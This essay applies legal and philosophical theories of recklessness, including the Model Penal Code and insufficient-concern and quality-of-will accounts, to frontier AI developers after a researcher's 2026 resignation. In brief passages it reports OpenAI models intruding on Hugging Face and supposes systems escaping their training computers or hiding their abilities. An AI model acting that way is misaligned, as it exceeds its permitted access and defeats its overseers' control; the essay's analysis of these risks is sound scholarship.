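# Recklessness as insufficient regard for others in frontier AI development

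## What recklessness means and why AI developers are accused of it

In September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and its rival OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). On 5 October he told the New York City Council that AI companies were "extremely reckless given the stakes", as reported in The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

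Both companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Calling them reckless means that they knowingly take an unjustifiable risk of harm to others, not just that their work is dangerous. Surgeons and dam engineers also knowingly impose risks on other people, but nobody considers them reckless for that alone. Frontier developers are unusual because some of their own leaders and staff warn of catastrophic risk (a chance of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction) but maintain that the benefits justify continuing.

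Coxon made somewhat different accusations against the two companies. He said many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had grasped them but believed that someone less careful would get there first if they did not. He called Anthropic's bet a "hubristic gamble", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. Recklessness usually means seeing a danger and carrying on, while failing to see a danger that one ought to see is closer to negligence. His charge of recklessness therefore fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, although The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) makes clear that he considers Anthropic's efforts genuine.

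Coxon told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His complaint is therefore about the companies' overall course, and he does not identify any particular test that Anthropic skipped. Some people also dispute that the danger is real. President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax", the Cyprus Mail reports. If he is right, most of the case against the developers fails, though people who believe in a danger and carry on regardless might still deserve some blame.

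### The definition in criminal law

Criminal lawyers have worked on the idea of recklessness more than anyone else. Their most influential definition is in the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and legal scholars, completed in 1962. According to Lehman and Phelps's reference article *Model Penal Code*, a large majority of American states changed their laws under the statute's influence. Under section 2.02, a person acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause harm. The disregard must also involve "a gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

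Conscious disregard means that the agent is aware of the risk and acts anyway. Even an obvious danger does not count if the agent never noticed it. On the usual reading, someone who worries about a risk but goes ahead still disregards it, because disregard does not require indifference.

The risk must also be substantial. Whether it is depends partly on how bad the harm would be, so a one-in-six chance of killing someone can qualify.

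A large risk may still be justifiable. In a 1955 passage reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, the Code's drafters gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that she knows will very probably kill the patient, reasonably thinking that the patient has no safer chance. She is not reckless, because she is trying to save the patient and has no better alternative. Under the Code, a court must therefore consider the purpose of the conduct as well as the degree of danger, so a developer's claims about curing diseases or ending poverty are relevant to whether its conduct is reckless.

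Recklessness requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act, which excludes ordinary lapses. A driver who goes slightly over the limit on an empty road takes a small unjustified risk, but plenty of law-abiding people do the same. The requirement is hard to apply to frontier AI because there is no long record of how law-abiding people build systems that might escape control. Developers can compare themselves with one another, but if all of them are racing, matching the others is little evidence that a developer is being careful enough.

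The Code recognizes three other culpable states of mind: purpose, knowledge and negligence. A roofer who throws old tiles into the street can illustrate all four.

| State of mind | What the roofer does |
|---|---|
| Purpose | He aims a tile at a man because he wants to hit him. |
| Knowledge | He tips a load onto a crowded pavement to be rid of it, practically certain that it will hit someone. |
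| Recklessness | He tosses tiles down without looking, aware that people sometimes walk below. |
| Negligence | He never thinks of passers-by, though any careful roofer would. |

Recklessness is thus between knowledge and negligence. The reckless roofer is aware of the danger, unlike the negligent one, but is not practically certain that harm will result. Coxon's accusation fits this middle category. He does not suggest that anyone at these companies wants a catastrophe, and his own estimate that loss of control is "more likely than not" on the current path is well short of practical certainty.

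The line between recklessness and negligence matters most for blame. Where a statute does not specify a state of mind (*mens rea*), the Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness. In *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (Simons, 2022; first published in 2003), the law professor Kenneth Simons sees that default as reflecting the liberal idea that culpability rests on a conscious choice to do wrong. Many states that otherwise followed the Code did not adopt the default, so the idea has never been universally accepted.

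English law moved this border and later moved it back. In *R v Caldwell*, in the early 1980s, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that a person could be reckless simply by giving no thought to an obvious risk. The rule looked harsh when prosecutors applied it to two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, thrown them under a plastic dustbin and left. The Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* reports that the fire caused about £1 million of damage and that everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had seen any risk of it spreading.

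In that case, *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords departed from *Caldwell*. Under the new test, the defendant must be aware of the risk, and taking it must be unreasonable in the circumstances he knows about. It remains somewhat unclear when the second requirement applies. In *R v BCZ* (2025), a father had pulled his four-year-old son's ear, and his lawyer argued in the Court of Appeal that the jury should have been asked whether the risk was unreasonable as well as whether he was aware of it. The prosecution replied that awareness is enough when the charge concerns how an act was done rather than its result. The court allowed the appeal because the jury had not been asked even whether the father was aware of the risk, and it left the question about unreasonableness for a later case.

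### Wrongness, blame and punishment

In ordinary speech, "reckless" can mean that an act was wrong, that the person who did it is to blame, or that the law should step in. One of these can be true without the others. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle has, in most people's view, acted wrongly, but she does not deserve blame. A man who breaks a promise to visit a dying friend may deserve a good deal of blame, but hardly anyone thinks a court should punish him.

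Lawyers and philosophers describe part of this difference as the distinction between justification and excuse. A justified act is permissible, as the surgeon's was, while an excused act is wrong but the person who did it deserves less blame or none. A driver who speeds through a crossing because a robber is holding a gun to his head has an excuse, at least if he could not reasonably have resisted.

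Developers offer both justifications and excuses, often together. The claim that AI will save more lives than it endangers is a justification. The claim that a company honestly and carefully judged the danger to be tiny is better understood as an excuse, which would apply if that judgment were wrong. "Our competitors would build it anyway" is harder to classify. It works as a justification if the company's participation makes the world safer, and as an excuse if the point is only that the pressure was hard to resist.

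The drafters of the Code allowed some punishment for negligence partly because the threat of punishment gives people another reason to take care. That reason concerns deterrence more than what the offender deserves. A legislature can also restrict an activity without blaming anyone. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, Fortune reported. He could defend such a bill solely on the grounds that AI development is dangerous.

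A court case may leave the moral question unanswered. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to adequately contain experimental AI systems. The suit centres on an incident in July in which OpenAI's models intruded on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disputes the allegations, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. The court may well find fault with how OpenAI contained those systems, or clear it, without deciding whether anyone should be building them.

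The subject here is moral blame. Criminal law is useful because it has the most developed theory of blame for taking risks, worked out over centuries of difficult cases. But its rules also have to be workable for juries and fair to defendants who may go to prison, so someone can be morally reckless without having committed a crime.

### Three invented developers

Real companies are hard to judge because they contain thousands of people with different beliefs and mixed motives, so it helps to begin with three invented developers, each a single person with full control of a company.

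- The worried developer believes that there is a 10% chance that her work will cause a catastrophe. She proceeds because she thinks that the benefits to the public are worth it.
- The confident developer believes that the chance of catastrophe is negligible, and proceeds.
- The indifferent developer believes in the same 10% chance as the worried one. He proceeds for profit and does not care what happens to other people.

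If all three build the same system with the same safeguards, the actual danger is identical, so any difference in how much blame they deserve must come from what they believe and why they act. The 10% figure is illustrative, though at least one safety researcher at Anthropic has publicly given a higher one.

The indifferent developer looks like a textbook case of recklessness. He knows the risk, and his own profit is a very poor reason to expose everyone else to it. His system might still do the public as much good as the worried developer's, whether or not he cares about that, which complicates the judgment.

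The confident developer is harder to fit into the legal scheme. Lawyers usually contrast awareness of a risk with inadvertence, but Simons points out that a person may also notice a risk and conclude, perhaps unreasonably, that it is tiny. American courts seem to have treated such cases differently. A New York defendant believed that he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab him without harm. He put three knives and a hatchet into the victim's chest, and the victim died. The state's highest court held that the jury should have been allowed to convict him of negligent homicide, a lesser offence than reckless manslaughter. A Texas court upheld a verdict of reckless manslaughter after a contest between a knife and a loaded gun, and apparently thought it irrelevant whether the defendant had considered the risk minimal.

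Even the broad *Caldwell* test did not clearly cover someone who had considered whether there was a risk and wrongly concluded that there was none. It covered people who gave a risk no thought and those who saw it and acted anyway.

### Who decides that a risk is unjustifiable

The worried developer is the hardest case of the three. She knows about the danger and takes it seriously, and a 10% chance of catastrophe is substantial by any reasonable standard. Whether she is reckless depends almost entirely on whether the risk is justifiable, and she thinks it is.

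The worried developer's belief that the benefits outweigh the danger does not settle whether she is legally reckless, at least on the usual view. Simons imagines a speeding driver who sees a pedestrian and tells his passenger that he can probably avoid the man, but that the risk is worth taking. A jury could readily find that this driver consciously disregarded a substantial risk, and his belief that it was worth taking would not help him. As Simons reads the Code, a defendant must know that the risk is substantial but need not know that it is unjustifiable. The legal scholar Joshua Dressler disagrees. He thinks the prosecution should have to prove that the defendant was aware that the risk was very likely unjustifiable. On Dressler's view, the developer's sincere belief means that she is not reckless, while on Simons's reading she may be reckless because she weighed the benefits and the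 danger badly.

The Code leaves the final judgment to a jury. Its drafters admitted that they could not state the standard without begging the question, and said the jury must examine the conduct and decide whether to condemn it. This is tolerable for speeding drivers because jurors know roughly what driving is for and how much danger it warrants. It is much less clear who could make this judgment about frontier AI, because its promised benefits are enormous and speculative. Even Coxon grants that the technology could bring "tremendous benefits". A criminal jury also usually meets after the harm, and the worst outcomes in question might leave no one alive to serve on it.

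Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that each company should set its own pace because liability for harm gives it a strong incentive to be careful, according to the Cyprus Mail. That incentive is weakest for the harms Coxon has in mind, which could destroy the company along with everyone who might sue it. Coxon thinks a company should not decide in its internal chat whether to take such a gamble, and that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Both their disagreement and the charge of recklessness depend on who is entitled to decide whether the benefits justify a risk to everyone's lives, when the people taking that risk say they do.

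## Recklessness as a choice that shows insufficient concern

On the insufficient-concern account of the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, all criminal culpability is recklessness. A choice is reckless if it shows insufficient concern for other people's legally protected interests, such as life, health and property. The account uses the risk-taker's own estimates of the danger and the benefit, but the law decides how much each matters.

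Alexander's *Insufficient concern* (2000) proposed this as a unified conception of criminal culpability. He and Ferzan then built a full theory of criminal law around it in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), with contributions from Stephen Morse. Alexander and Ferzan are retributivists, who think offenders should be punished no more than they deserve, and they hold that people deserve punishment only for what they choose. Most of the theory's surprising consequences come from this claim about choice.

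### The rule

The book reduces the criminal law to one instruction, which Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, his 2010 review of the book, quotes and examines. Act only if the interests you are trying to advance outweigh the risks to other people, as you estimate those risks, once you have discounted the interests by the chance of actually advancing them. With one possible harm and one possible benefit, an act passes if:

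probability of harm × size of harm < probability of benefit × size of benefit

Both probabilities are the agent's own estimates. If an act endangers several people or interests, the agent adds up the risks.

Suppose a driver speeds through a town, believing that this creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. He has a very sick passenger and believes that reaching the hospital sooner will raise her chance of survival by 5 percentage points. Over 1,000 such journeys, he would expect to kill one pedestrian and save 50 passengers, so he is not reckless if every life counts equally. Now suppose he is alone and speeding to get to a film on time. Over 1,000 journeys, he would still expect to kill one pedestrian. Even if we valued a life at only $10 million, he would be reckless unless arriving on time was worth at least $10,000 per film.

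Both verdicts depend on what the driver believed about the danger, not on whether he was right. He is still blameless if the passenger was only pretending to be ill, and still culpable if the streets on the way to the cinema happened to be empty. Thinking the film was worth the risk does not excuse him, because his choice is judged by his own estimate of how likely each outcome was, but not by his own view of how much each outcome matters. Whose values should decide how much each outcome matters is a separate and difficult question.

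*The Essence of Culpability* (2009), the book's chapter on recklessness, also argues that "substantial" is not a separate requirement from "unjustifiable". A very small risk can therefore be reckless if the reason for taking it is bad enough. In an example from Simons, Franklin commits a crime under this theory by strolling through a crowd solely because he hopes that somebody will collide with him and get hurt.

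The paper accepts verdicts of this kind. In one of its examples, Frankie drives carefully to the house of a person she intends to murder. The paper classifies the drive itself as reckless, because even careful driving endangers people and this trip benefits nobody. It also argues that the law should punish only gross deviations from reasonable conduct, so Franklin might not be prosecuted, though his stroll would still be blameworthy. Simons would give more weight to consent. Most people don't mind others driving carefully near them for slight reasons, so he thinks Frankie's drive would probably be justifiable if she also dropped a friend at a store on the way. It is much harder to presume that people consent to a 10% chance of catastrophe.

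### Knowledge and purpose as forms of recklessness

Alexander and Ferzan replace the Model Penal Code's ranking of purpose, knowledge and recklessness with two variables: how likely the agent thinks the harm is, and what reasons he has for risking it.

Knowledge is recklessness with a very high estimate of the risk. The roofer may put the chance of hitting someone at 5% when he tosses his old tiles down without looking, and at close to 100% when he tips a load onto a crowded pavement, but his reason is the same both times. Purpose is recklessness with about the worst reason a person can have. If the roofer aims a tile at a man he wants to hurt, his estimate may be quite low because the man is some way off and hard to hit, but he is still highly culpable because of his reason for throwing it.

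This makes the Code's ranking a rough guide at best. Someone who, for a thrill, takes a one-in-six chance of killing a stranger may be more culpable than someone who knowingly kills to prevent several other deaths.

Simons doubts that two variables are enough to determine how culpable someone is. He imagines that Kim and Larry both want to kill him. Larry fires at point-blank range and puts his chance of success at 99%. Kim shoots from across the room because she enjoys a challenge, and puts hers at 30%. By their own estimates, Kim imposes less than a third of the risk that Larry does, but Simons finds it hard to believe that she is significantly less culpable.

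Simons also borrows a case from the legal scholar Leo Katz about a driver rushing sick people to hospital. If the driver takes a 20% risk of killing a pedestrian to save one passenger, on average he saves five lives for each one he takes. If he knowingly runs over a pedestrian to save five passengers, the ratio is the same, yet this seems much harder to justify. Simons concludes that knowledge differs from recklessness in kind and not only in degree.

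The authors can reply to some extent, because they allow that reasons range from evil to weighty, and they discuss a case much like Katz's. A tunnel may be worth building even though the work will probably kill several people, but perhaps not if the drilling is sure to kill one known man who lives beside the site and cannot move away. They suggest that some acts may be justifiable only if many people share the risk. But then applying the rule takes more than multiplying and adding. Simons expects that a full account of good and bad reasons would be at least as elaborate as the codes that the theory is supposed to simplify.

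### Whether jurors can tell knowledge from recklessness

Experiments on mock jurors bear on whether ordinary people see a difference here. For *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues wrote 150 scenarios and ran five experiments to test whether people sort and punish mental states as the Model Penal Code assumes. In the first experiment, subjects chose punishments without legal definitions. In the next two, they either read the Code's definitions once or could consult them throughout. In the fourth, subjects had to identify the mental states, and in the fifth they chose punishments after practising that task.

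Subjects regularly and accurately distinguished purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, even without the definitions. They could not reliably tell knowing from reckless conduct, and jury instructions did not solve the problem. According to a columnist for Justia, a legal website, this matters in court because a knowing homicide in Colorado carried a mandatory 16 to 48 years in prison, while a reckless one carried a non-mandatory 2 to 6 years.

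The finding is roughly what Alexander and Ferzan would predict if knowledge and recklessness are points on one scale. It supports that view only weakly, though, because the wording of the definitions may explain the result. Justia's columnist argues that both definitions mix what the defendant believed with what was actually likely, and leave jurors to guess what to do when these differ. In such cases, the insufficient-concern account uses the defendant's belief. Mott and Solomon, in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, also found that the labels available to jurors affect their answers. In three of their five studies, run in 2017, mock jurors were less likely to say that someone caused a harm "knowingly" when they could say "recklessly" instead.

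In *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*, Jones, Montague and Yaffe report a brain-imaging experiment in which knowing and reckless brain states differed. That suggests a real psychological difference, but not necessarily a difference in blame. Shen and colleagues found that their subjects generally punished in line with the Code, which treats negligence as culpable. That part of their results is awkward for the theory, because Alexander and Ferzan would not punish negligence at all.

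### Negligence and mistaken beliefs

The authors give two main arguments for dropping negligence. The first is that a person who has not noticed a danger has no reason, from her point of view, to act differently, and it is unfair to punish her for failing to do what she could not do. The second is that nobody can define the "reasonable person" without being arbitrary. A reasonable person who knew every relevant fact would never cause unjustified harm, while one who knew only what the defendant knew would also miss the danger.

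They illustrate this with a case whose verdict most people will find hard to accept. Sam and Ruth are giving a dinner party for guests who could help their careers. They put their small child in the bath with the water running and go downstairs to say hello, correctly believing that they have plenty of time to get back. They become so absorbed in making a good impression that they forget about the child, with tragic results. Under the theory, Sam and Ruth are not culpable for forgetting, because once the thought had left their minds they had no power to retrieve it.

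Simons thinks a sensible standard lies between the two extremes: a person with the defendant's actual beliefs, but with the attention and judgment that the community can fairly expect. In his variation on the story, Sam and Ruth remember the child but reassure each other that they would hear a splash or a scream if anything went wrong. This inference is grossly unreasonable and comes from their preoccupation with their social standing. But they sincerely believe that the child is safe, so they appear not to be culpable under the theory. A developer who is sure that his engineers would notice a model misbehaving could be making the same mistake for much the same reason.

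On Alexander and Ferzan's theory, someone who runs a red light with a vague sense that this is dangerous counts as aware of the specific risks she would name if she stopped to think. Simons compares her with a driver who looks down to change a CD. He could name the risks just as quickly, but on their theory he is innocent because he had no thought of danger. Blame then depends on whether the person had a vague sense of danger, and Simons doubts that this question always has an answer.

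They also allow blame for an earlier choice. A man who gets drunk in a pub without handing over his car keys may be culpable for getting drunk, because he might then drive dangerously, even if he sees no danger once he is driving. Similarly, a developer who cancels a safety test because she fears the result makes a culpable choice at that point, whatever she later believes. This seems to be the theory's best response to convenient ignorance, although it covers only people who knew they were avoiding something.

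A deeper objection concerns the difference between factual mistakes, about what will happen or how likely it is, and evaluative mistakes, about how much it matters. Alexander and Ferzan excuse only factual mistakes. On their view, Sam and Ruth would be culpable if they had thought that there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of the child drowning and that an uninterrupted party was worth that risk. Walen (2010) argues in *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck* that this position is incoherent, because people can no more change their values at the moment of action than they can suddenly notice a danger they have missed. He thinks that truly vicious people usually consider their concern for others sufficient and their critics sanctimonious fools. If inability excuses people who miss a danger, it should also excuse people who care too little about it, which would leave very few people to blame.

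Walen thinks both kinds of mistake can be culpable. *Crime and Culpability* admitted that it could only assert the distinction, not fully defend it. In *Reflections on Crime and Culpability* (2018), Alexander and Ferzan gave moral ignorance a chapter. They leaned towards the view that someone who does not see a consideration as a moral reason is not blameworthy for ignoring it, and conceded that the challenge to their theory was potentially devastating and still stood. Their *A Reply to Our Critics* (2022) nevertheless describes the second book as reflecting on their views rather than rethinking them.

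That is an important gap for applying the theory to AI developers. The theory's whole case against someone who estimates the danger correctly but weighs it badly depends on the claim that evaluative mistakes are not an excuse.

The legal philosopher Douglas Husak, one of the critics they answer in that reply, thinks they have overlooked a middle position. They say that a father deciding whether morality requires an honour killing must conclude either that it does or that it does not, so he cannot be reckless about it. Husak points out that people are often unsure whether what they are doing is wrong, as he is about letting his own cat roam outdoors. In his view, someone who sees a substantial chance that an act is wrong and does it anyway is culpable if it is wrong, but less so than someone who knows that it is. This seems right to me from ordinary experience, and many AI researchers appear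 to have such doubts.

### Why results do not count

Alexander and Ferzan hold that results make no difference to culpability, because people control their choices but not everything that follows from them. A driver who races round a blind bend and just misses another car is as culpable as one who hits the car and kills everybody in it, if both had the same beliefs and reasons. In another of their examples, twenty people each fire a rifle at a victim in order to join a gang, knowing that only one rifle contains a live round. All twenty seem equally to blame, whoever fired the live round.

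Critics therefore do not have to wait for a disaster before calling an AI developer reckless. If a company took an unjustifiable risk, a good outcome would not make its choice any better.

Walen replies that luck affects everything people have to answer for. If two investors take equal care and one loses money, that investor cannot demand a share of the other's profit. Someone who culpably chooses wrongly likewise risks having to answer for the harm. He adds that punishing people who cause harm shows the victims that they matter. The authors counter the general point well by arguing that if bad luck increases blame, good luck ought to reduce it. Walen's argument about victims also concerns punishment more than blame, and it would hardly apply to a catastrophe that left no survivors.

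Husak worries that the theory loses sight of wrongdoing altogether. Alexander and Ferzan would replace murder, theft and every other offence with the single crime of showing insufficient concern. Husak can see how there might be only one culpable state of mind, but not why there should then be only one crime. A legal system that punished only intentional acts could still distinguish homicide from burglary.

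He also thinks that the authors bring wrongdoing back when they discuss failures to act. A woman might walk past a desperate beggar, believing that he will die without her help and that leaving him is murder. If culpability depends only on what she believes, she should be as culpable as a murderer. But the authors would not hold her liable, because she has no actual duty to help. They require one of the usual grounds for a duty: a special relationship, a voluntary undertaking, a statute, or having created the danger. The last ground would matter for AI developers, because a company that discovers that its system is dangerous and leaves it running could be culpable for doing so, even if it had good reason to think the system was safe at the start.

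### Which act releases the risk

In *The Locus of Culpability*, Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2009) argue that people are to blame only for the act that unleashes an unjustifiable risk they no longer completely control, and they treat everything before that act as preparation. On this view, a gunman who aims at a victim, hears a siren and runs away is not guilty of attempted murder, because he could still have decided not to shoot. Simons calls this requirement "precariously proximate to the precipice of the preposterous", though he finds most of the theory extreme but coherent.

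Walen describes a man with a gun who chases another man through a crowd, looking for a clean shot, and loses him. The theory seems to make the gunman culpable only for causing fear, like a practical joker with a toy gun. The reply would be that people who carry loaded guns usually know that they might drop them or that the guns might go off in a struggle. A man who knows this has already released a small risk of death and is culpable for that. But this reply does not cover someone too confident to think of such accidents, and it makes his culpability depend on the chance of an accident when the obvious wrong is that he is trying to kill somebody.

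Alexander and Ferzan's examples mostly involve guns and cars, but their test also applies to AI. Applying it to a developer means identifying when she first believes she might be unable to stop the harm.

Training is mere preparation only if she is certain that she can delete the system before it affects anyone. If she thinks it might escape the computers she trains it on, or hide its abilities until it is too late, training already exposes others to that risk. Internal use can expose them to a larger one, because employees give the system tools, connect it to other software and start to rely on its work. After the July intrusion on Hugging Face, a well-informed developer would find it difficult to claim complete control over all its unreleased systems.

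Release is the clearest case. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained system behaves, anyone can copy them and the company cannot get them back. If it instead runs the model on its own computers, it can switch the model off but cannot undo what has already happened. A company may also release a risk by publishing a technique it expects less careful rivals to use, since under the theory, people are also blameworthy if they unjustifiably increase the chance that others will do wrong.

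So a developer cannot answer every accusation by saying that the dangerous model is still in the laboratory. But under the last-act requirement, critics have no basis for blaming a company for plans it can still abandon. Coxon's fear of what competition will push Anthropic to do later may be a good reason to regulate the company now, but on this theory it is not yet a reason to blame the company.

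### The three developers under the theory

A developer who is confident that the risk is negligible is not reckless, even if that confidence is foolish. According to Coxon, some people at OpenAI have not fully grasped the stakes. They are not reckless either, unless they chose not to look or have some inkling of the danger that they would admit to if asked. But a risk of killing everybody has to be very small to be negligible. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and the developer would need a reason good enough to outweigh them.

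If the worried developer's 10% chance of catastrophe is a chance that everyone dies, the expected toll is 800 million deaths, not counting future generations. If she also thinks she has a 50% chance of delivering the benefits, they must be worth more than saving 1.6 billion lives to justify the risk. She sincerely thinks they are, but she is still reckless if she has weighed the risks and benefits badly enough.

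A developer who is anxious about the danger can still show insufficient concern by choosing to take the risk. Alexander and Ferzan describe Darla, who plays Russian roulette with Abe, a man she is very fond of, and kills him. She may be devastated, but her choice to pull the trigger still shows insufficient concern, because they mostly use that term for an unjustified choice, not a feeling. Simons notes that they do not always use it this way. For example, they say that someone who has more time to reflect and still takes the same risk for the same reasons shows insufficient concern to a greater extent. By that standard, years of careful thought could make the worried developer more culpable than someone who rushed into the same decision.

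The indifferent developer is plainly reckless if profit is the only reason he can offer for taking the risk. But under the proposed jury instructions, any justifying reason he knows of also counts, even if it does not motivate him. If he knows that his system could cure diseases but doesn't care, the cures still count in his favour, and he may be no more culpable than the worried developer. People disagree about whether such reasons should count, and many will feel that a theory that treats the two developers alike has missed something, since the indifferent one would have gone ahead even without the cures.

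## Blame for lack of care: quality-of-will accounts

Most people would blame a developer who does not care what happens to other people more than one who worries about them. Quality-of-will accounts build a theory of blame on that reaction. They hold that blame depends on the care, indifference or ill will towards others that an act expresses, and that an agent deserves more blame the further her care falls short of what she owes them.

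P. F. Strawson started the modern discussion with his essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). He noticed that resentment depends on more than the severity of the injury. A stranger who shoves you may be pushing you clear of a car, moving you aside as if you did not exist, or trying to hurt you. The bruise may be the same each time, but you would thank the stranger in the first case and resent him in the other two. On his view, blame is a reaction to the "good or ill will or indifference or lack of concern" that other people show in their behaviour (quoted in Antill, *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing*).

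The philosopher Nomy Arpaly later gave a more exact account of good will. As Ingram sets it out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Klutzy*, a person has good will when she responds to moral reasons, the features that make an act right or wrong. If one man gives money to Oxfam to relieve suffering and another gives it for the tax benefit, only the first is responding to what makes the gift right. A person can respond to moral reasons without thinking about morality, as a niece does when she visits her sick uncle in hospital just to cheer him up.

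Blame, like praise, depends on the quality of will an action shows. Someone who lies to a friend because the truth would be awkward shows a lack of good will. Someone who hits a man in order to make him suffer is worse, because the attacker is drawn to the suffering itself, which Arpaly calls ill will. But a woman who fails to return a borrowed book because she is severely depressed may take her promise as seriously as anyone. She is not to blame, because her illness keeps her from acting on that care.

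Arpaly's account does not require a moment of choice. This matters for risk, because people often endanger others without ever deciding to.

### Indifference to a risk

In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), the legal philosopher Duff asks why we hold people responsible for harm they foresee but do not want. One answer is that they chose to bring it about. Another is that by going ahead they show how little the victim's interests matter to them. Either answer is grounds for condemning someone who sees a serious risk and takes it for a bad reason, but the two lead to different conclusions about someone who fails to see the risk.

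Duff's main example is a Scottish robbery in which a young man named Miller killed his victim by hitting him hard on the head with a piece of wood. Suppose Miller was so intent on the robbery that it never occurred to him that the blow might kill. On a theory that bases blame on choice, he was not reckless about the man's life, because he did not choose to endanger it. Duff thinks he was reckless, because he could have failed to notice the danger of such a hard blow only if he cared nothing for the man's life.

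Duff calls this attitude "practical indifference". It consists in what the act itself shows about how much the victim matters to the agent, not in a feeling that accompanies the act, so Miller could be indifferent to a danger he had not noticed. English judges have sometimes reasoned similarly. In *Sheppard*, a child neglect case, the House of Lords accepted that parents could be guilty even if they did not realize that their child's health was at risk, provided that they failed to realize it because they did not care.

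However, failing to notice a danger is often weak evidence of not caring. Duff imagines a bridegroom who misses his wedding because he was in the pub with friends and forgot about it. His bride would probably not believe that he cared much about marrying her. But Sam and Ruth, who forgot their child in the bath during a dinner party, may have loved the child as much as most parents do. People forget things that matter greatly to them, especially when they are tired or distracted. Failing to notice a danger is evidence of indifference only when indifference is the best explanation, and Antill accordingly allows that genuine forgetfulness can be an excuse.

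The legal scholar Peter Westen gives attitudes a similar role but defines their object differently. Westen, as quoted in Sarch's *Who Cares What You Think?* (2017), says that a person is blameworthy for breaking a criminal law if he was motivated by a disrespectful attitude towards the interests the law protects. An excuse then works by showing that he lacked this attitude. A sleepwalker who knocks someone downstairs shows no attitude. A man who fires a gun he believes to be empty acts deliberately, but he has less disrespect for his victim's life than he appears to. The confident developer offers this second kind of excuse when he says he thought his system was safe.

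Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, takes indifference to mean caring less than one should about the rights and interests of others. It comes in degrees and does not mean having no feelings. He compares two manufacturers. One studies the risks and benefits of a design thoroughly and wrongly concludes that the benefits are slightly greater. The other does no research because it wants to rush the product to market. Simons thinks the first is less culpable, even though it knew more about the danger.

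Alexander and Ferzan could blame the second manufacturer only for an earlier choice not to investigate a danger that someone there suspected, though most people who sell machinery or drugs do suspect some danger.

### Where this differs from a theory of choice

Quality-of-will accounts also differ from a theory of choice when both agents know about the risk. Suppose two hauliers each drive a tanker of acid through the same village for the same fee, and each believes the chance of a fatal leak is 1 in 10,000. The first dislikes taking the risk. She asked whether the bypass was open, learned it was closed, and paid for an extra valve that reduced the chance of a leak to that level. The second has a newer tanker that came with the valve. He read the figure in the manual, did not ask about the bypass, and would have taken the shorter road through the village even if the bypass had been open.

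Alexander and Ferzan hold that the two journeys are equally culpable or equally innocent, because the drivers believed they were taking the same risk and had the same reason for taking it. The first driver made a good choice when she bought the valve, but that was a separate act. On a quality-of-will account, the second driver deserves more blame, because he was ready to endanger a village without asking whether he needed to.

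This difference does not depend on how the drivers felt. If the second driver had also asked about the bypass and bought the valve, but felt nothing, Duff and Simons would see no reason to treat his crime as worse. Alexander and Ferzan could still reply that the second driver merely has a worse character, which is not the same as doing something worse. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how closely an attitude must be connected to an act to affect blame for that act.

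Sarch thinks an act is culpable to the degree that it manifests insufficient regard for the interests that the law protects. The agent may lack regard to a much greater degree than the act shows. In one of his examples, Jack and Jill each use software to take fractions of a cent from many bank accounts, $500 in all. Jack considers it a harmless prank. Jill hates her neighbours and would kill them if she could, but this is the most damage she can do now. Sarch thinks the two thefts are about equally culpable in criminal law, even though Jill's hatred caused hers.

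Sarch thinks a person shows insufficient regard, in the relevant sense, when the reasons against an unjustified act fail to stop them from doing it. Those reasons failed to the same extent with Jack and Jill. The second haulier's failure to ask about the bypass is part of his conduct, so it can count against him on a view like Sarch's. His willingness to take the village road even if the bypass had been open is different, because he never had the chance to act on it.

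Sarch limits this to criminal culpability. He describes a would-be bomber who accepts a bribe to call off his attack and paints his fence instead. The man has committed no crime, but Sarch thinks he is highly blameworthy morally. Simons also thinks that people can deserve moral blame, but not punishment, for callous attitudes that never affect what they do. For a moral charge of recklessness, it seems most sensible to say that such attitudes can make us think worse of a developer but do not make her more reckless unless they affect how she takes the risk.

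### Can an intentional wrongdoer show more care than a reckless one?

If blame depends on how much someone cares about others, a person who deliberately harms someone may deserve less blame than a person who only risks harming someone. Antill argues that this is common. He compares Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck for more than nine minutes, with women who killed abusive partners after planning to do so. The law generally treats premeditated killing as worse than reckless killing. But many of the women had first gone to the police, relatives or shelters, while Chauvin had several safer ways to make an arrest and used none of them.

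Antill supports this with a simple measure of concern, adapted from the law of negligence. If someone goes ahead with an act that might kill, the benefit must have mattered to him at least as much as the victim's life, discounted by the chance of killing. This puts a ceiling on how much he valued the life:

weight given to the life ≤ weight given to the benefit ÷ probability of death

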